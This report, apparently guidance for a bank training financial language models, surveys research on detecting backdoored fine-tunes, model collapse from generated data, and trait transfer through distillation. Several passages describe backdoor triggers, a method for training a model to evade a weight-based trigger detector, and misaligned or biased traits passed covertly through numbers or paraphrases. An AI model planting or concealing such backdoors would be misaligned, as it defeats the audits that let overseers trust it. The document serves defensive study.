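Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, measured how much this matters. They made five harmless and eight harmful versions of OpenAI's GPT models, using data for the harmful ones in which each example looked harmless by itself. An auditing agent built from Claude Sonnet 4 examined each version 20 times and gave it a risk score from 0 to 10. The tools available to the agent varied between runs, and the columns show the share of harmful versions it caught at three false-alarm rates.

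| Tools | No false alarms | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question the original and fine-tuned models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Run a standard safety benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Read the training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Read the data, question both models, adapt the benchmark to the suspected attack | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All of these, plus data summaries and the ability to run code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

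The agent learned almost nothing from questions alone. It did much better when it could find a suspicious phrase or a cipher in the training data and then try it on both models. A bank therefore needs to keep the exact fine-tuning dataset, and should ask the seller for that dataset when it buys a fine-tuned model. The false-alarm rates come from only 100 audits of five harmless models, so a 1% rate means one false alarm. If one in 100 of a bank's models were poisoned, the 56.2% setting would still produce nearly two false alarms for each correct one.

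The bank can also compare the fine-tuned model's parameters with the original's. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) subtracts the original parameters from the fine-tuned ones and calculates how strongly the difference acts on each token. Any fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others, so the method needs about five clean fine-tuned versions to establish what is normal. It then picks the token furthest above normal. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens without running the suspect model.

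This worked on 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. The method wrongly flagged two of six clean models when their training settings differed from those of the comparison set. Correcting for the overall size of the changes reduced that to none, but six is a small sample. A method with a true false-alarm rate of 39% would flag none of six clean models about one time in 20.

Khilar also defeated the method by adding the method's own score to the training penalty. The method then failed to name the trigger in any of the eight models tested this way, and their backdoors worked as well as before. An outsider who plants documents has no control over the training penalty, so this weakness matters mainly for models that somebody else trained. The method also can't find a backdoor that was already in the original model, because the subtraction cancels it out. The tests don't cover models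 much above a billion parameters.

### Change only the company's name

Besides comparing companies on the same headlines, the bank can compare each company with no name at all, as in *Evaluating Company-specific Biases in Financial Sentiment Analysis using Large Language Models* (2024). A model rates the same sentence about financial performance from 1 (bad) to 5 (good), once with the company's name in the prompt and once without it:

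bias = score with the name − score without the name

If a sentence about falling sales scores 2 with no company name and 4 with "Norvale" in the prompt, the bias is +2. The bank would average this difference over many sentences. It should also repeat the test with the company's ticker symbol, former names and main products.

A famous company may score well because most articles about it were favourable. Running the same prompts through the model from before fine-tuning helps to distinguish this kind of bias from a planted one. If the famous company's average bias is +0.5 in both models and Norvale's has risen from +0.1 to +0.8, the fine-tuning data about Norvale should be investigated. The rise may still have a harmless cause. The comparison can also miss poison that was already in the original model, since both versions could then show the same bias.

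### Search for an unknown trigger

When the bank doesn't suspect a particular trigger, it can try to extract the trigger from the model. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner that relies on poisoned models' tendency to memorise the examples that created the backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains the steps. The scanner prompts the model with the formatting markers that normally surround a conversation, which can make it repeat pieces of its training data. It then tries phrases from that output as triggers and ranks them by their effects. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its output much less varied. Part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't need the exact phrase.

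TechForge (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. Microsoft tested models of up to 14 billion parameters. It says the method needs the model's files and works best when the trigger always produces the same response. A sentiment label is a fixed response, but a model with only three possible labels already has little variety in its output, so a drop in variety may be a weaker signal in the bank's case.

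Without such a guided search, triggers rarely appear. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) collected 512 unprompted outputs from a model with a backdoor about Harry Potter, and only one was related to the backdoor. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) fed each output back in as the next prompt, which needs no access to the model's files. This found triggers in 2.16% of rounds, while repeating the same prompt found them in 0.83%. Clean models gave false alarms in 0.17% of rounds, when they happened to use words close to the trigger. If rounds were independent, 100 of them would find an average trigger 89% of the time and raise a false alarm on a clean model 16% of the time.

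These rates are probably optimistic for a real attack, because an attacker can choose how intensely to train a model on poisoned data. Yan, Mo and colleagues varied this intensity in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*. Some detectors that did well on standard benchmarks did significantly worse when the training was gentler or more aggressive than usual.

### Look inside the model

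A trigger also changes the model's internal activity. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models of one and eight billion parameters in which a fixed phrase switched the output from English to French or German. Certain patterns of activity distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. But the researchers already knew the trigger, and some of the patterns that detected it did not control the behaviour. A bank could use such patterns to watch for a known trigger, which is easier than discovering an unknown one.

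The Harry Potter experiment comes closer to discovery. Its researchers scored the 512 outputs by how differently the suspect model and a matched model processed them. The only related output, a question about a book title, ranked second. The outputs ranked first and third were meaningless numbers, so someone would still have had to recognise the question as the clue.

### Why a clean result is not proof

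A model with a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens has about 2.4 billion possible two-token phrases. At 1,000 tests a second, a bank could try them all in about four weeks, but three-token phrases would take almost 3,800 years. A trigger based on style or subject has no fixed list of phrases to try.

Khilar summarises proofs that an attacker can hide a backdoor so well that no efficient test of the parameters will reveal it. The proofs cover simpler networks and image models, and assume the attacker sets the parameters directly. An attacker who can only poison the data may be unable to install such a backdoor, because the model would have to learn it from examples. This gives the bank another reason to trust a model it trained itself more than one it downloaded, even if both pass the same tests.

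A bank that reports a clean result should therefore list the triggers, companies and behaviours it tested. Combining checks from different stages also helps. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* that defences designed for one stage of fine-tuning rarely stopped attacks from another. The table shows the checks most likely to reveal each of the main faults.

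| Fault | Checks that can reveal it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| One false story copied many times | Duplicate removal | Rewritten versions |
| The same false claim in many different articles | Grouping documents by company, checking claims against filings | No automatic screen is reliable |
| Trigger made of odd words or random characters | Unusual-text scores, word counts by label, trigger search | Attackers who train the model to evade the search |
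| Company name or ordinary word as trigger | Word influence (SCOUT), paired prompts, accuracy by company | Honest differences between companies |
| Trigger based on sentence structure or style | Outliers in embeddings, SCOUT, test headlines rewritten in different styles | Many attacks survive screening |
| False labels with no trigger | A second person's labels, accuracy by label | Test labels from the same annotator |
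| Bad financial advice | Expert review, review by another model, misalignment forecast, questions on unrelated subjects | Subtle errors |
| Traits passed on through harmless-looking text from another model | Comparison of behaviour before and after fine-tuning | Content screens see nothing wrong |
| Backdoor already in a downloaded model | Trigger search, internal activity, paired prompts across companies | No trusted original for comparison |

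## Decide how much model-generated text to admit

Other models will have written some of the text that passes the bank's screens, and some of that text will be useful, as the generated answers were at Nomura. The bank might also generate extra examples of rare events, or use this year's model to label next year's headlines.

Model collapse becomes a risk when each year's model learns mostly from the output of the previous year's model. How much generated text the bank can safely admit depends on what other data it keeps in the training set and on who or what checks the generated text.

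### How a model loses information

The best-known account of model collapse comes from Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trace the collapse to sampling error, the limits of the model and the limits of training.

Sampling error does most of the damage. Suppose one in 20,000 of the headlines a model writes is about a bond default, and the bank generates 20,000 headlines to train the next model. The chance that none of them mentions a default is

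(1 − 1/20,000)^20,000 ≈ 0.37

If that happens, the next model will have no examples of defaults to learn from and will generate none. A common subject can shrink in one round and recover in the next, but a subject that disappears completely won't return unless somebody adds outside data.

A model may also be too simple for its data. If returns come from a mixture of calm and crisis periods, a single bell curve can't describe them, however many samples the bank has. Finally, the training procedure may not find the best parameters, even with a flexible enough model and unlimited data.

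Shumailov and colleagues call the loss of rare cases early collapse. In late collapse, the model's output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data. Early collapse is the more realistic worry for a bank, because overall accuracy may barely change while the model gets worse at handling headlines about defaults.

*Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) estimates how quickly words disappear in a simple statistical model. The time before a word disappears is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original text. A term that occurs ten times would tend to vanish about ten times sooner than one that occurs 100 times.

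### The experiment on Wikipedia text

Shumailov and colleagues tested the effect on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, which cut its average perplexity from 115 to 34. Then they split the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. They trained the next model on this generated text, which was as large as the original dataset, and repeated the process with each new model. They ran each experiment five times.

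In one version of the experiment, the researchers trained on the data five times per round and kept none of the original text for later rounds. The paper describes the result as "losing some performance, from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which is hard to reconcile with the starting perplexity of 34. The increase was 59–82% if perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points, or 40% if it rose from 20 to 28.

The second reading seems more likely. In *Position*, a critical review of this research, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) examined a chart in the experiment's 2023 preprint and found that perplexity rose at first, then fell and levelled off at 12.5–50% above the first model's.

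In the other version, the researchers made ten passes through the data per round and mixed in a random 10% of the original text. They report only minor degradation but give no figure. This is encouraging, but the retained text may not account for all of the improvement, because the number of passes also changed. The original articles also supplied the prompts in both versions, so they indirectly influenced even the models trained without original text.

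Average perplexity doesn't show how individual passages changed. Given a text about medieval church towers, the first model kept writing about architecture but muddled its dates. The ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Most of the later models' output became more predictable, but some became so strange that the original model would never have written it. Penalising repetition, to rule it out as the cause, made the models perform even worse.

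A bank would notice jackrabbits. It might not notice that its model had stopped distinguishing a missed coupon payment from a late one.

### A bell curve fitted a hundred times

A calculation shows why extreme cases disappear first. Suppose the bank has *n* daily returns on a portfolio, with true variance σ². It fits a normal distribution by maximum likelihood, choosing the mean and variance that make the data most probable. It then throws the data away, draws *n* new returns from the fitted distribution and fits again.

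The fitted variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. Measured from the true mean, that average would be σ². But the sample mean misses the true mean by σ²/*n* in squared terms, on average, and lies closer to its own data. The expected result is therefore

E[fitted variance] = σ² − σ²/*n* = (1 − 1/*n*) σ²

Every round multiplies by the same factor, so after *t* rounds

E[fitted variance] = (1 − 1/*n*)^*t* × σ²

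With *n* = 100, the spread shrinks as follows. The last column gives the chance of a return at least three original standard deviations below the mean, assuming returns are normally distributed with that spread and the mean is unchanged.

| Rounds | Expected variance | Standard deviation | Chance of the extreme loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 1 in 740 |
| 10 | 90.4% | 95.1% | 1 in 1,240 |
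| 50 | 60.5% | 77.8% | 1 in 17,000 |
| 100 | 36.6% | 60.5% | 1 in 2.8 million |

Assuming 250 trading days a year, a loss that should occur about once in three years would occur about once in 11,000 years under the hundredth model. That model still assigns fairly normal probabilities to ordinary days. If the bank used its output to train another model on market behavior, the crisis would be missing from the training data.

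The 36.6% is an average over many runs. The median run keeps only about 13% of the variance, while roughly 8% of runs end with more than they started with. Xu, He and Cheng (2025) prove a more extreme version of this in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*. If the bank already knows the true mean, the variance in almost every run still tends towards zero, but a few runs with very large variances keep the average from ever shrinking.

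Holding the mean fixed is also a simplification, because the fitted mean drifts from round to round. After 100 rounds it would typically be about 0.8 original standard deviations from the true mean. If it drifted downwards, large losses could seem more likely than they are.

The calculation illustrates only the mechanism, which removes the extremes long before the average looks wrong. It does not forecast what a language model will do. A language model has billions of parameters rather than two, and it learns from far more than 100 samples. With 10,000 samples per round, the bell curve would keep 99% of its variance after 100 rounds. Those rounds would take a century for a bank that retrains every year, and the calculation assumes that the bank adds no new data in that time. Real markets also crash more often than a normal distribution predicts.

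### Replacing old data or adding to it

The result depends on the assumption that the old data is thrown away. Shumailov's published paper misstated this part of the theory, and Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2025) confirmed in *Author Correction* that the mathematics covers only the case in which each round uses only the newest model's output, which researchers call replacement. Under accumulation, developers keep the original data and every later batch, and add the new output to them.

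Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared the two in a linear model. In the bank's terms, each headline is a list of *d* numbers and its sentiment score is a weighted sum of them plus random noise with variance σ². The first model learns the weights from *m* real examples. In each later round, the latest model scores the same *m* headlines again, with fresh noise, and the next model learns from those scores. After *t* rounds, the expected squared error on real data is

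replacement: σ²*d* / (*m* − *d* − 1) × *t*

accumulation: σ²*d* / (*m* − *d* − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*t*²)

The formulas assume that the *d* numbers are uncorrelated and equally variable, that *m* is at least *d* + 2, and that every round adds the same number of examples.

The factor in front is the error of the first model, which was trained only on real data. Under replacement, each round adds that much error again. Under accumulation, the batch from round *i* makes up only 1/*i* of the data, so its noise is scaled by 1/*i* in the weights and by 1/*i*² in the squared error. The total error never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times the first model's error.

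Gerstgrasser and colleagues also consider an intermediate case where the bank discards the real data but generates a dataset as large as the accumulated one would have been. The table shows the error as a multiple of the first model's error.

| Rounds | Replacement | Replacement with ever more generated data | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.28 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
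| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

More data helps a good deal, but the error in the middle column still grows without limit. Keeping the earlier data, including the real examples, is the only thing that prevents this.

The researchers then trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. Under accumulation, the models stayed as good as the first one or improved slightly. Under replacement, they got worse with each round. A larger generated dataset slowed the decline but didn't stop it, and generating text at a low temperature, which makes a model choose likely words more often, sped it up. A bank that wants rare events in its generated data should therefore avoid low temperatures.

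These stories are an easy test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so even the "real" data was model-generated, and stories for small children contain few rare facts for a model to lose.

In an experiment on pictures of faces, however, accumulation greatly slowed the decline but did not stop it. After several rounds, the generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but details such as glasses had disappeared. If financial text behaves similarly, a bank's model could lose some detail about unusual companies even if the bank keeps all its original data.

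The linear model cannot show that kind of loss because it reuses the same real headlines in every round and regenerates only their scores. Headlines about defaults therefore stay in the data even when their scores are wrong. This makes the linear model a better description of a bank that uses a language model to label real headlines than of one that uses it to write new ones.

In this theory, accumulation also never improves on the first model, because all the generated scores derive from the same real examples and cannot contain information that those examples lacked. In Nomura's project, by contrast, the model that wrote the answers had learned things from its own training data that the smaller model hadn't. Text from a stronger outside model can therefore add information that a model's own output can't. But the outside model has its own errors, and *What happens when generative AI models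 train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) notes that researchers have hardly studied the long-term effects of models training on one another's data.

### Whether even 1% is too much

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) are much more pessimistic in *Strong Model Collapse*. They claim that model-generated data can cause collapse even if it makes up only 1% of the training data, meaning that adding more data eventually stops improving the model.

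They also use a linear model, but they mix real and generated examples in a single round. With *m* examples in total, a generated share *p*, and many more examples than inputs, the squared error in their simplest case is about

σ²*d*/*m* + *p*²*c*²

Here *c* is the typical gap between generated and true labels, excluding random noise. As the bank adds data, the first term shrinks, but the second does not as long as the generated share stays the same, so adding data cannot bring the error below the second term.

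The size of that floor matters more than its existence. Taking the square root, the model ends up wrong by about *p* × *c*. Suppose sentiment scores run from −1 to 1 and the generated scores are typically off by 0.2:

| Generated share | Error that more data cannot remove |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.002 |
| 10% | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0.1 |

An error of 0.002 would make no practical difference to a sentiment score. The 1% claim is mathematically sound, but it establishes only that an error floor exists, and the bank needs to know whether that floor is high enough to affect its decisions. A developer who spends heavily on larger datasets has more reason to worry about small shares of model-generated text, because the extra data eventually stops reducing the error.

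This paper's definition of synthetic data is also very broad, and includes any training data that follows a different pattern from the data the model will be tested on. Analysts' notes written by people under old accounting rules would count as synthetic. In this theory, the harm comes from the mismatch, so generated data that matched the real data perfectly would do no harm.

The two linear models seem to contradict each other because they assume different kinds of error. Gerstgrasser and colleagues give each batch fresh random noise, which partly cancels out as batches accumulate, so the error stays bounded even as the generated share climbs towards 100%. The gap *c* in the other model is systematic, as when a labelling model always marks share buybacks as good news, and averaging over more examples doesn't remove it. A bank's generated data will contain both kinds of error, and accumulation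 leaves the systematic kind in place.

Dohmatob and colleagues also tested a real language model, a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, on another collection of simple stories. They mixed stories written by the model with the originals. Although the generated stories were coherent, even moderate amounts of them slowed the improvement that normally comes with more training data. The researchers expect the improvement to stop eventually, but with mixed data they observed only the slowdown.

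They also trained larger versions, with up to 204 million parameters, entirely on generated stories. The larger models did better with fewer than 10 billion tokens and worse with more than 30 billion. A bank that tests its data mix on a small model should therefore not assume that the same mix will work for a larger one.

### One result, opposite verdicts

Part of the disagreement is about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues reviewed 28 papers on the subject and found eight definitions. The right-hand column below lists a suggested measure that a bank could use for each.

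| What "collapse" means | What a bank could measure |
|---|---|
| Average error rises catastrophically | Accuracy on human-labelled headlines |
| Average error rises at all | The same, against a model without generated data |
| Average error grows without limit over the rounds | The same test, repeated every year |
| Variety shrinks towards nothing | Number of different phrases and labels in the output |
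| More data brings less improvement than it should | Accuracy at several dataset sizes |
| Whole categories vanish or blur together | Confusion between, say, defaults and downgrades |
| Rare cases disappear | Accuracy on crises and small companies |
| The model invents things absent from real data | Claims checked against filings |

Researchers can disagree about whether the same result shows model collapse. In one study of generated faces, a standard error measure doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues thought that, since the error had stopped rising, the result showed that accumulation avoids collapse. A bank has to decide for itself whether double the error is acceptable.

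Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most alarming predictions depend on conditions that large developers don't meet. Developers keep old data, add new data from people and models, filter it better each year and train on more of it. With these practices, Schaeffer and colleagues don't expect average performance to fall catastrophically.

Schaeffer and colleagues also calculated how long total collapse would take in Shumailov's simplest model, where the data consists of separate outcomes and each round resamples them. The expected number of rounds is proportional to the number of samples times the variety of the original data. At the scale of the public web, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the beginning of collapse. This is reassuring about total collapse, but much less so for a bank concerned about rare events, which vanish much earlier. Schaeffer and colleagues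 expect models to lose some rare data, but consider it unclear how much and how quickly.

The optimism of Schaeffer and colleagues also concerns the pretraining of the largest models, whereas a bank's fine-tuning can easily meet the conditions they call unrealistic. If a bank has last year's model label 20,000 new headlines and trains this year's model only on those, it is replacing its old data. Even if it keeps everything, it may train each year on a fixed number of examples drawn from its growing archive. The researchers note that test error seems to stabilise in this case too, but nobody has proved that it must.

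### More samples, fresh data and a checker

Research from 2025 offers three ways to slow or prevent collapse.

The bank could generate more data in each round, but Xu and colleagues show that the amount has to grow faster than linearly with the number of rounds, and faster still if the fitting method is biased. In their simplest example, estimating a mean, doubling the generated data every round keeps the squared error at no more than twice that of an estimate from the real data alone. But ten doublings would turn the bank's 20,000 examples into about 20 million. Storing the original examples would preserve the same information without that expense.

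Collecting fresh real data makes more sense. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (He, Xu and Cheng, 2025) studies a developer who gathers new real data each round but has lost the earlier real data and has only the last model's output to represent it. Privacy rules can put a bank in this position, for example by requiring it to delete customers' messages after a time. In this case the generated data can be useful because it carries some information about the deleted data.

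The bank should not weight real and model-generated data equally, however. When it has equal amounts of each, the best weight for the real data is in some cases 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. For estimating a mean, this weight lowers the long-run squared error to about 62% of the error from using the newest real data alone, compared with 67% if the bank pools the two equally. The gain assumes that the distribution behind the data stays the same from round to round. In finance it often changes, and the bank would then want to give the fresh data more weight.

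A third option is to have a person or another model reject bad examples before training. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, trained an image model on only 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on its own output. The generated digits deteriorated badly without checking, but when a checker filtered each batch, they became clearer and eventually looked similar to those from a model trained on all 60,000 images in the collection.

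The checker adds outside information, which can make the model better than the original data would allow, but it also adds its own mistakes. In the linear version of the problem, Yi and colleagues prove that repeated filtering draws the model towards the checker's estimate of the truth. A stricter checker changes how fast this happens, but not where the model ends up. Unless the checker is unbiased, the early gains level off and may reverse.

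For example, a checker might be good at spotting garbled headlines but treat every share buyback as good news. In the first few rounds, the bank's model improves because the checker removes garbled examples. Later, the model also treats every buyback as good news, even when the company can't afford it. The checker would accept those labels, so its approval rate wouldn't reveal the error. Yi and colleagues report that experiments fine-tuning a small language model to summarise news were consistent with the theory.

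A checker can also reduce the variety of the training data. If it selects examples by how plausible they seem, it may reject a correct description of a crisis because crises are unusual.

### What the bank can do

The bank should keep its original human-written documents and labels, and never overwrite them with a model's versions. Storage is cheap, and the formulas and experiments support this measure more strongly than any other. The originals should include material from past crises, even if it is decades old, because the bank can't collect it again.

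Keeping the originals doesn't help if few of them are used in training. Suppose the bank starts with 20,000 human-written examples, 40 of them about defaults, and adds 20,000 generated ones every year. After nine years, only 10% of the archive is human-written. If the bank then draws 20,000 examples at random, it will get about 2,000 of the originals, including about four of the 40 about defaults. It should include all the rare originals in every training run and draw at random only from the rest.

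A cap on the generated share is harder to set, because none of these studies gives a safe figure for a financial model. The language-model experiments used encyclopedia articles, children's stories and general news. The linear theory suggests that halving the generated share halves the systematic error, so a cap helps. A bank whose generated labels are accurate can set a higher cap than one whose labels are poor.

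A single cap for the whole dataset can also hide a high share of generated text on one subject. If the bank adds 360 generated examples about defaults to its 40 real ones, generated text makes up only 1.8% of a set of 20,000 but 90% of the examples about defaults. The bank should set separate limits for subjects where mistakes are costly, and generate extra examples there only if experts can read them all. It can apply these limits only to text it knows a model wrote, and staff may have filed model-written summaries in the archive without marking them.

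Verification works best when the checker relies on something other than the model that wrote the example. The bank can compare a generated statement about Norvale's annual loss with the company's filing, and have a person relabel a sample of the model-labelled headlines. Nomura's checker lacked this independence. Checking the facts won't catch hidden traits that pass from one model to another through harmless-looking text.

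Before training, the bank should also compare each generated batch with human text on the same subjects. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, list the warning signs: common words become more frequent, the number of different phrases falls, and performance on rare names gets worse. These signs are easy to measure, and they don't depend on the disputed claims that Xie and Hu treat as settled. One such claim is that collapse is practically irreversible, but a bank that has kept its original data and an earlier model can start again from them.

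The bank will get the most useful evidence by running its own comparison. It can fine-tune one copy of its model on human-written examples only, and others on sets that are 10%, 25% and 50% generated data, keeping the settings the same. Each set should include all the human-written examples, so that any difference in results comes from the added text. Fine-tuning runs can take less than an hour, as Khaybullina's did, so the bank can repeat each one several times to measure how much results vary by chance. For the 50 million documents used in continued pretraining, it would have to use a smaller model or part of the corpus.

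People should write and label the test headlines, and the test should include enough rare events to reveal a drop in accuracy on them. If a model gets 80% of 400 crisis headlines right, chance moves its score by about two percentage points. The bank could then detect a drop of about six points between two copies of the model, or a somewhat smaller one if it compares their answers headline by headline. With only 40 crisis headlines, it would miss drops smaller than about 18 points. If the copy trained with generated data does better overall but worse on the crisis headlines, the bank should remove generated examples until the crisis score recovers, even if the overall score falls.

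## Check what a student model inherits from its teacher

A bank that trains a model on another model's answers is using distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher model. The usual aim is a model that has much of the teacher's skill but costs less to run. The student can also pick up the teacher's mistakes and preferences, sometimes from text that would look fine to a careful reader.

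In the simplest form of distillation, the teacher writes text and the student learns from it as it would from any other example. If the teacher labels the Norvale headline "positive", the student's penalty is −log of the probability it gave to "positive". The bank can instead train the student on the teacher's probabilities, say 70% positive, 25% neutral and 5% negative. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, use this penalty for each token:

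penalty = sum over all possible tokens of *s* × log(*s* ÷ *t*)

Here *s* is the student's probability for a token and *t* is the teacher's. A student that gives the three labels 50%, 40% and 10% has a penalty of about 0.09, and the penalty falls to zero only when its probabilities match the teacher's. The teacher's probabilities give the student more information than a single label would, because they show that the teacher gave "neutral" a substantial probability.

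### Who teaches financial models

Fin-R1, from Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, and DianJin-R1, from Alibaba Cloud, are two financial reasoning models from 2025. In both projects, the developers used DeepSeek-R1, a much larger general model, to generate solutions to financial questions, discarded those with wrong final answers, and fine-tuned smaller Qwen2.5 models on the rest. They used another language model to help check the solutions.

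At Nomura and Dragon LLM, larger models also wrote and checked training examples. In each project, at least one student model came from the same developer as the model that checked the examples.

All of these checks examine only the text, so they can catch a wrong sum or a garbled explanation but not a trait that passes to the student through correct answers.

### A preference hidden in numbers

Cloud and colleagues described such a trait in *Nature* in April 2026 and called the effect subliminal learning. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), they instructed GPT-4.1 to favour a particular animal or tree, had it generate only numbers, and trained a student on those numbers. The student then named the teacher's favourite over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite.

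The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code. Training on numbers from a misaligned teacher made the student produce harmful answers, even after the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the animal experiment independently. They told a model that it loved a certain animal and asked it to continue sequences of random numbers. From 30,000 answers they removed any that weren't properly formatted numbers, kept 10,000 of the rest, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on them. A control student received numbers from the same model without the instruction. This control is essential, because fine-tuning on numbers could by itself change which animal a model names.

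The original finding held up, but the effect varied a great deal. Preferences for politicians generally transferred more strongly than preferences for animals. In a Qwen model with seven billion parameters, the control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of answers, while the student of a teacher with a preference for Trump named him in about 78%. Yet the same model became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on numbers from teachers with a preference for those animals. The effect was weaker in Gemma than in Qwen, and almost absent in Ministral.

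Inspecting the numbers would not have helped much. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish the biased teacher's sequences from the control's, and it ranked a random pair correctly about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

None of these studies gave a teacher a financial preference, such as for one company's shares. A preference for a politician is probably a closer comparison than a preference for owls, because the training corpus contains many opinions about individual politicians and companies.

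### Why unrelated text can carry a trait

A short calculation shows how this can happen when teacher and student start from the same base model. Let *d* be the small change in parameters that gave the teacher its preference. For any input, let *J* be the matrix of how much each output changes when each parameter changes slightly. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about *Jd*. If training takes a small step of size *η* to reduce the squared difference, it changes the student's parameters by about *ηJ*ᵀ*Jd*. To see whether this moves the student towards the teacher, multiply the step by *d*:

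*d*ᵀ(*ηJ*ᵀ*Jd*) = *η*|*Jd*|² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the step never points away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) explain in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* that Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem to this effect for a single, sufficiently small step, but real training takes thousands of steps. In most of the experiments, the teacher got its preference from an instruction rather than from changed parameters, so the calculation fits them only loosely.

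It does suggest why the base model matters. If the student starts from a different base model than the teacher, the gap between their outputs reflects every difference between the two models, and there is no particular reason to expect that closing it will move the student along *d*.

Part of the signal can be as simple as how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that matched only their frequencies. This preserved 40–92% of the transfer in small Pythia models, but only 5–36% in OLMo models. Earlier studies of chat models found that similar changes removed most of the effect.

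### Faithful paraphrases

A bank might have a model paraphrase its headlines to get more examples for training a sentiment model. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) tested paraphrases in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, using GPT-4.1 nano as both teacher and student. They told the teacher that it loved dolphins, then had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals. A second model scored how well each paraphrase kept the original meaning, and the researchers discarded any that scored 0.95 or less out of 1 or contained words associated with dolphins.

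After training on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases, the student named dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than a student of a neutral teacher. The increase was 11.1 points for eagles and two to three points for elephants and wolves. For owls, the difference could have been due to chance.

The researchers then gave the dolphin-loving teacher sentences that insulted dolphins. It paraphrased them faithfully, and the student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points. Another model checked the accepted paraphrases, and the researchers inspected those it flagged by hand. They found softened or reversed insults in only about 0.3%, too few to be a likely explanation for the rise.

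If the same thing happens with companies, a teacher biased towards Norvale could accurately reword bad news about the company and still make the student more favourable towards it. Adding negative headlines to balance the dataset would then not reliably correct the bias.

### Teachers from another family

Choosing a teacher unrelated to the student seems an obvious precaution, and it works fairly well when the training data is numbers. Tang and colleagues trained thousands of small students under many settings and counted those whose preference for the target animal was stronger than every control student's. The table gives the gains among the students that passed this test.

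| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain (points) | Largest gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Same starting parameters, pretraining text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

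Transfer therefore does not require a shared base model, although it is usually far weaker without one. The largest gains show that a few pairs of unrelated models transfer strongly, but nobody can yet predict which ones. Swapping the teacher and student can also change the result a lot.

Larger models follow the same pattern. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, trained each student on the 10,000 number sequences, out of 40,000, that seemed most likely to influence it. A Qwen student gave misaligned answers 45.2% of the time when its teacher was a malicious Qwen model, but at most 0.42% of the time when its teacher was a malicious Llama or Gemma model. More data can produce a small effect across model families. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Llama student named cats in a few percent of answers, up from none in 1,000,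 after training on a million sequences from a cat-loving Qwen teacher. A Qwen student named cats in 57–80% of answers.

Traits pass between model families much more easily through ordinary prose. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker could use harmless-looking answers to pass on a liking for a politician, a religion or a country. The table shows how often three students named two of the targets as favourites after learning from a Gemma teacher. Students trained on clean data never named either.

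| Student | Ronald Reagan | Catholicism |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 6% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen3-14B | 96% | 12% |

The Reagan data least affected the student from the teacher's model family, so a bank can't rank its risks by family alone when the teacher writes prose. Financial reasoning is also prose, so using a teacher and student from different families, as Fin-R1 and DianJin-R1 do, may offer less protection than the number experiments suggest.

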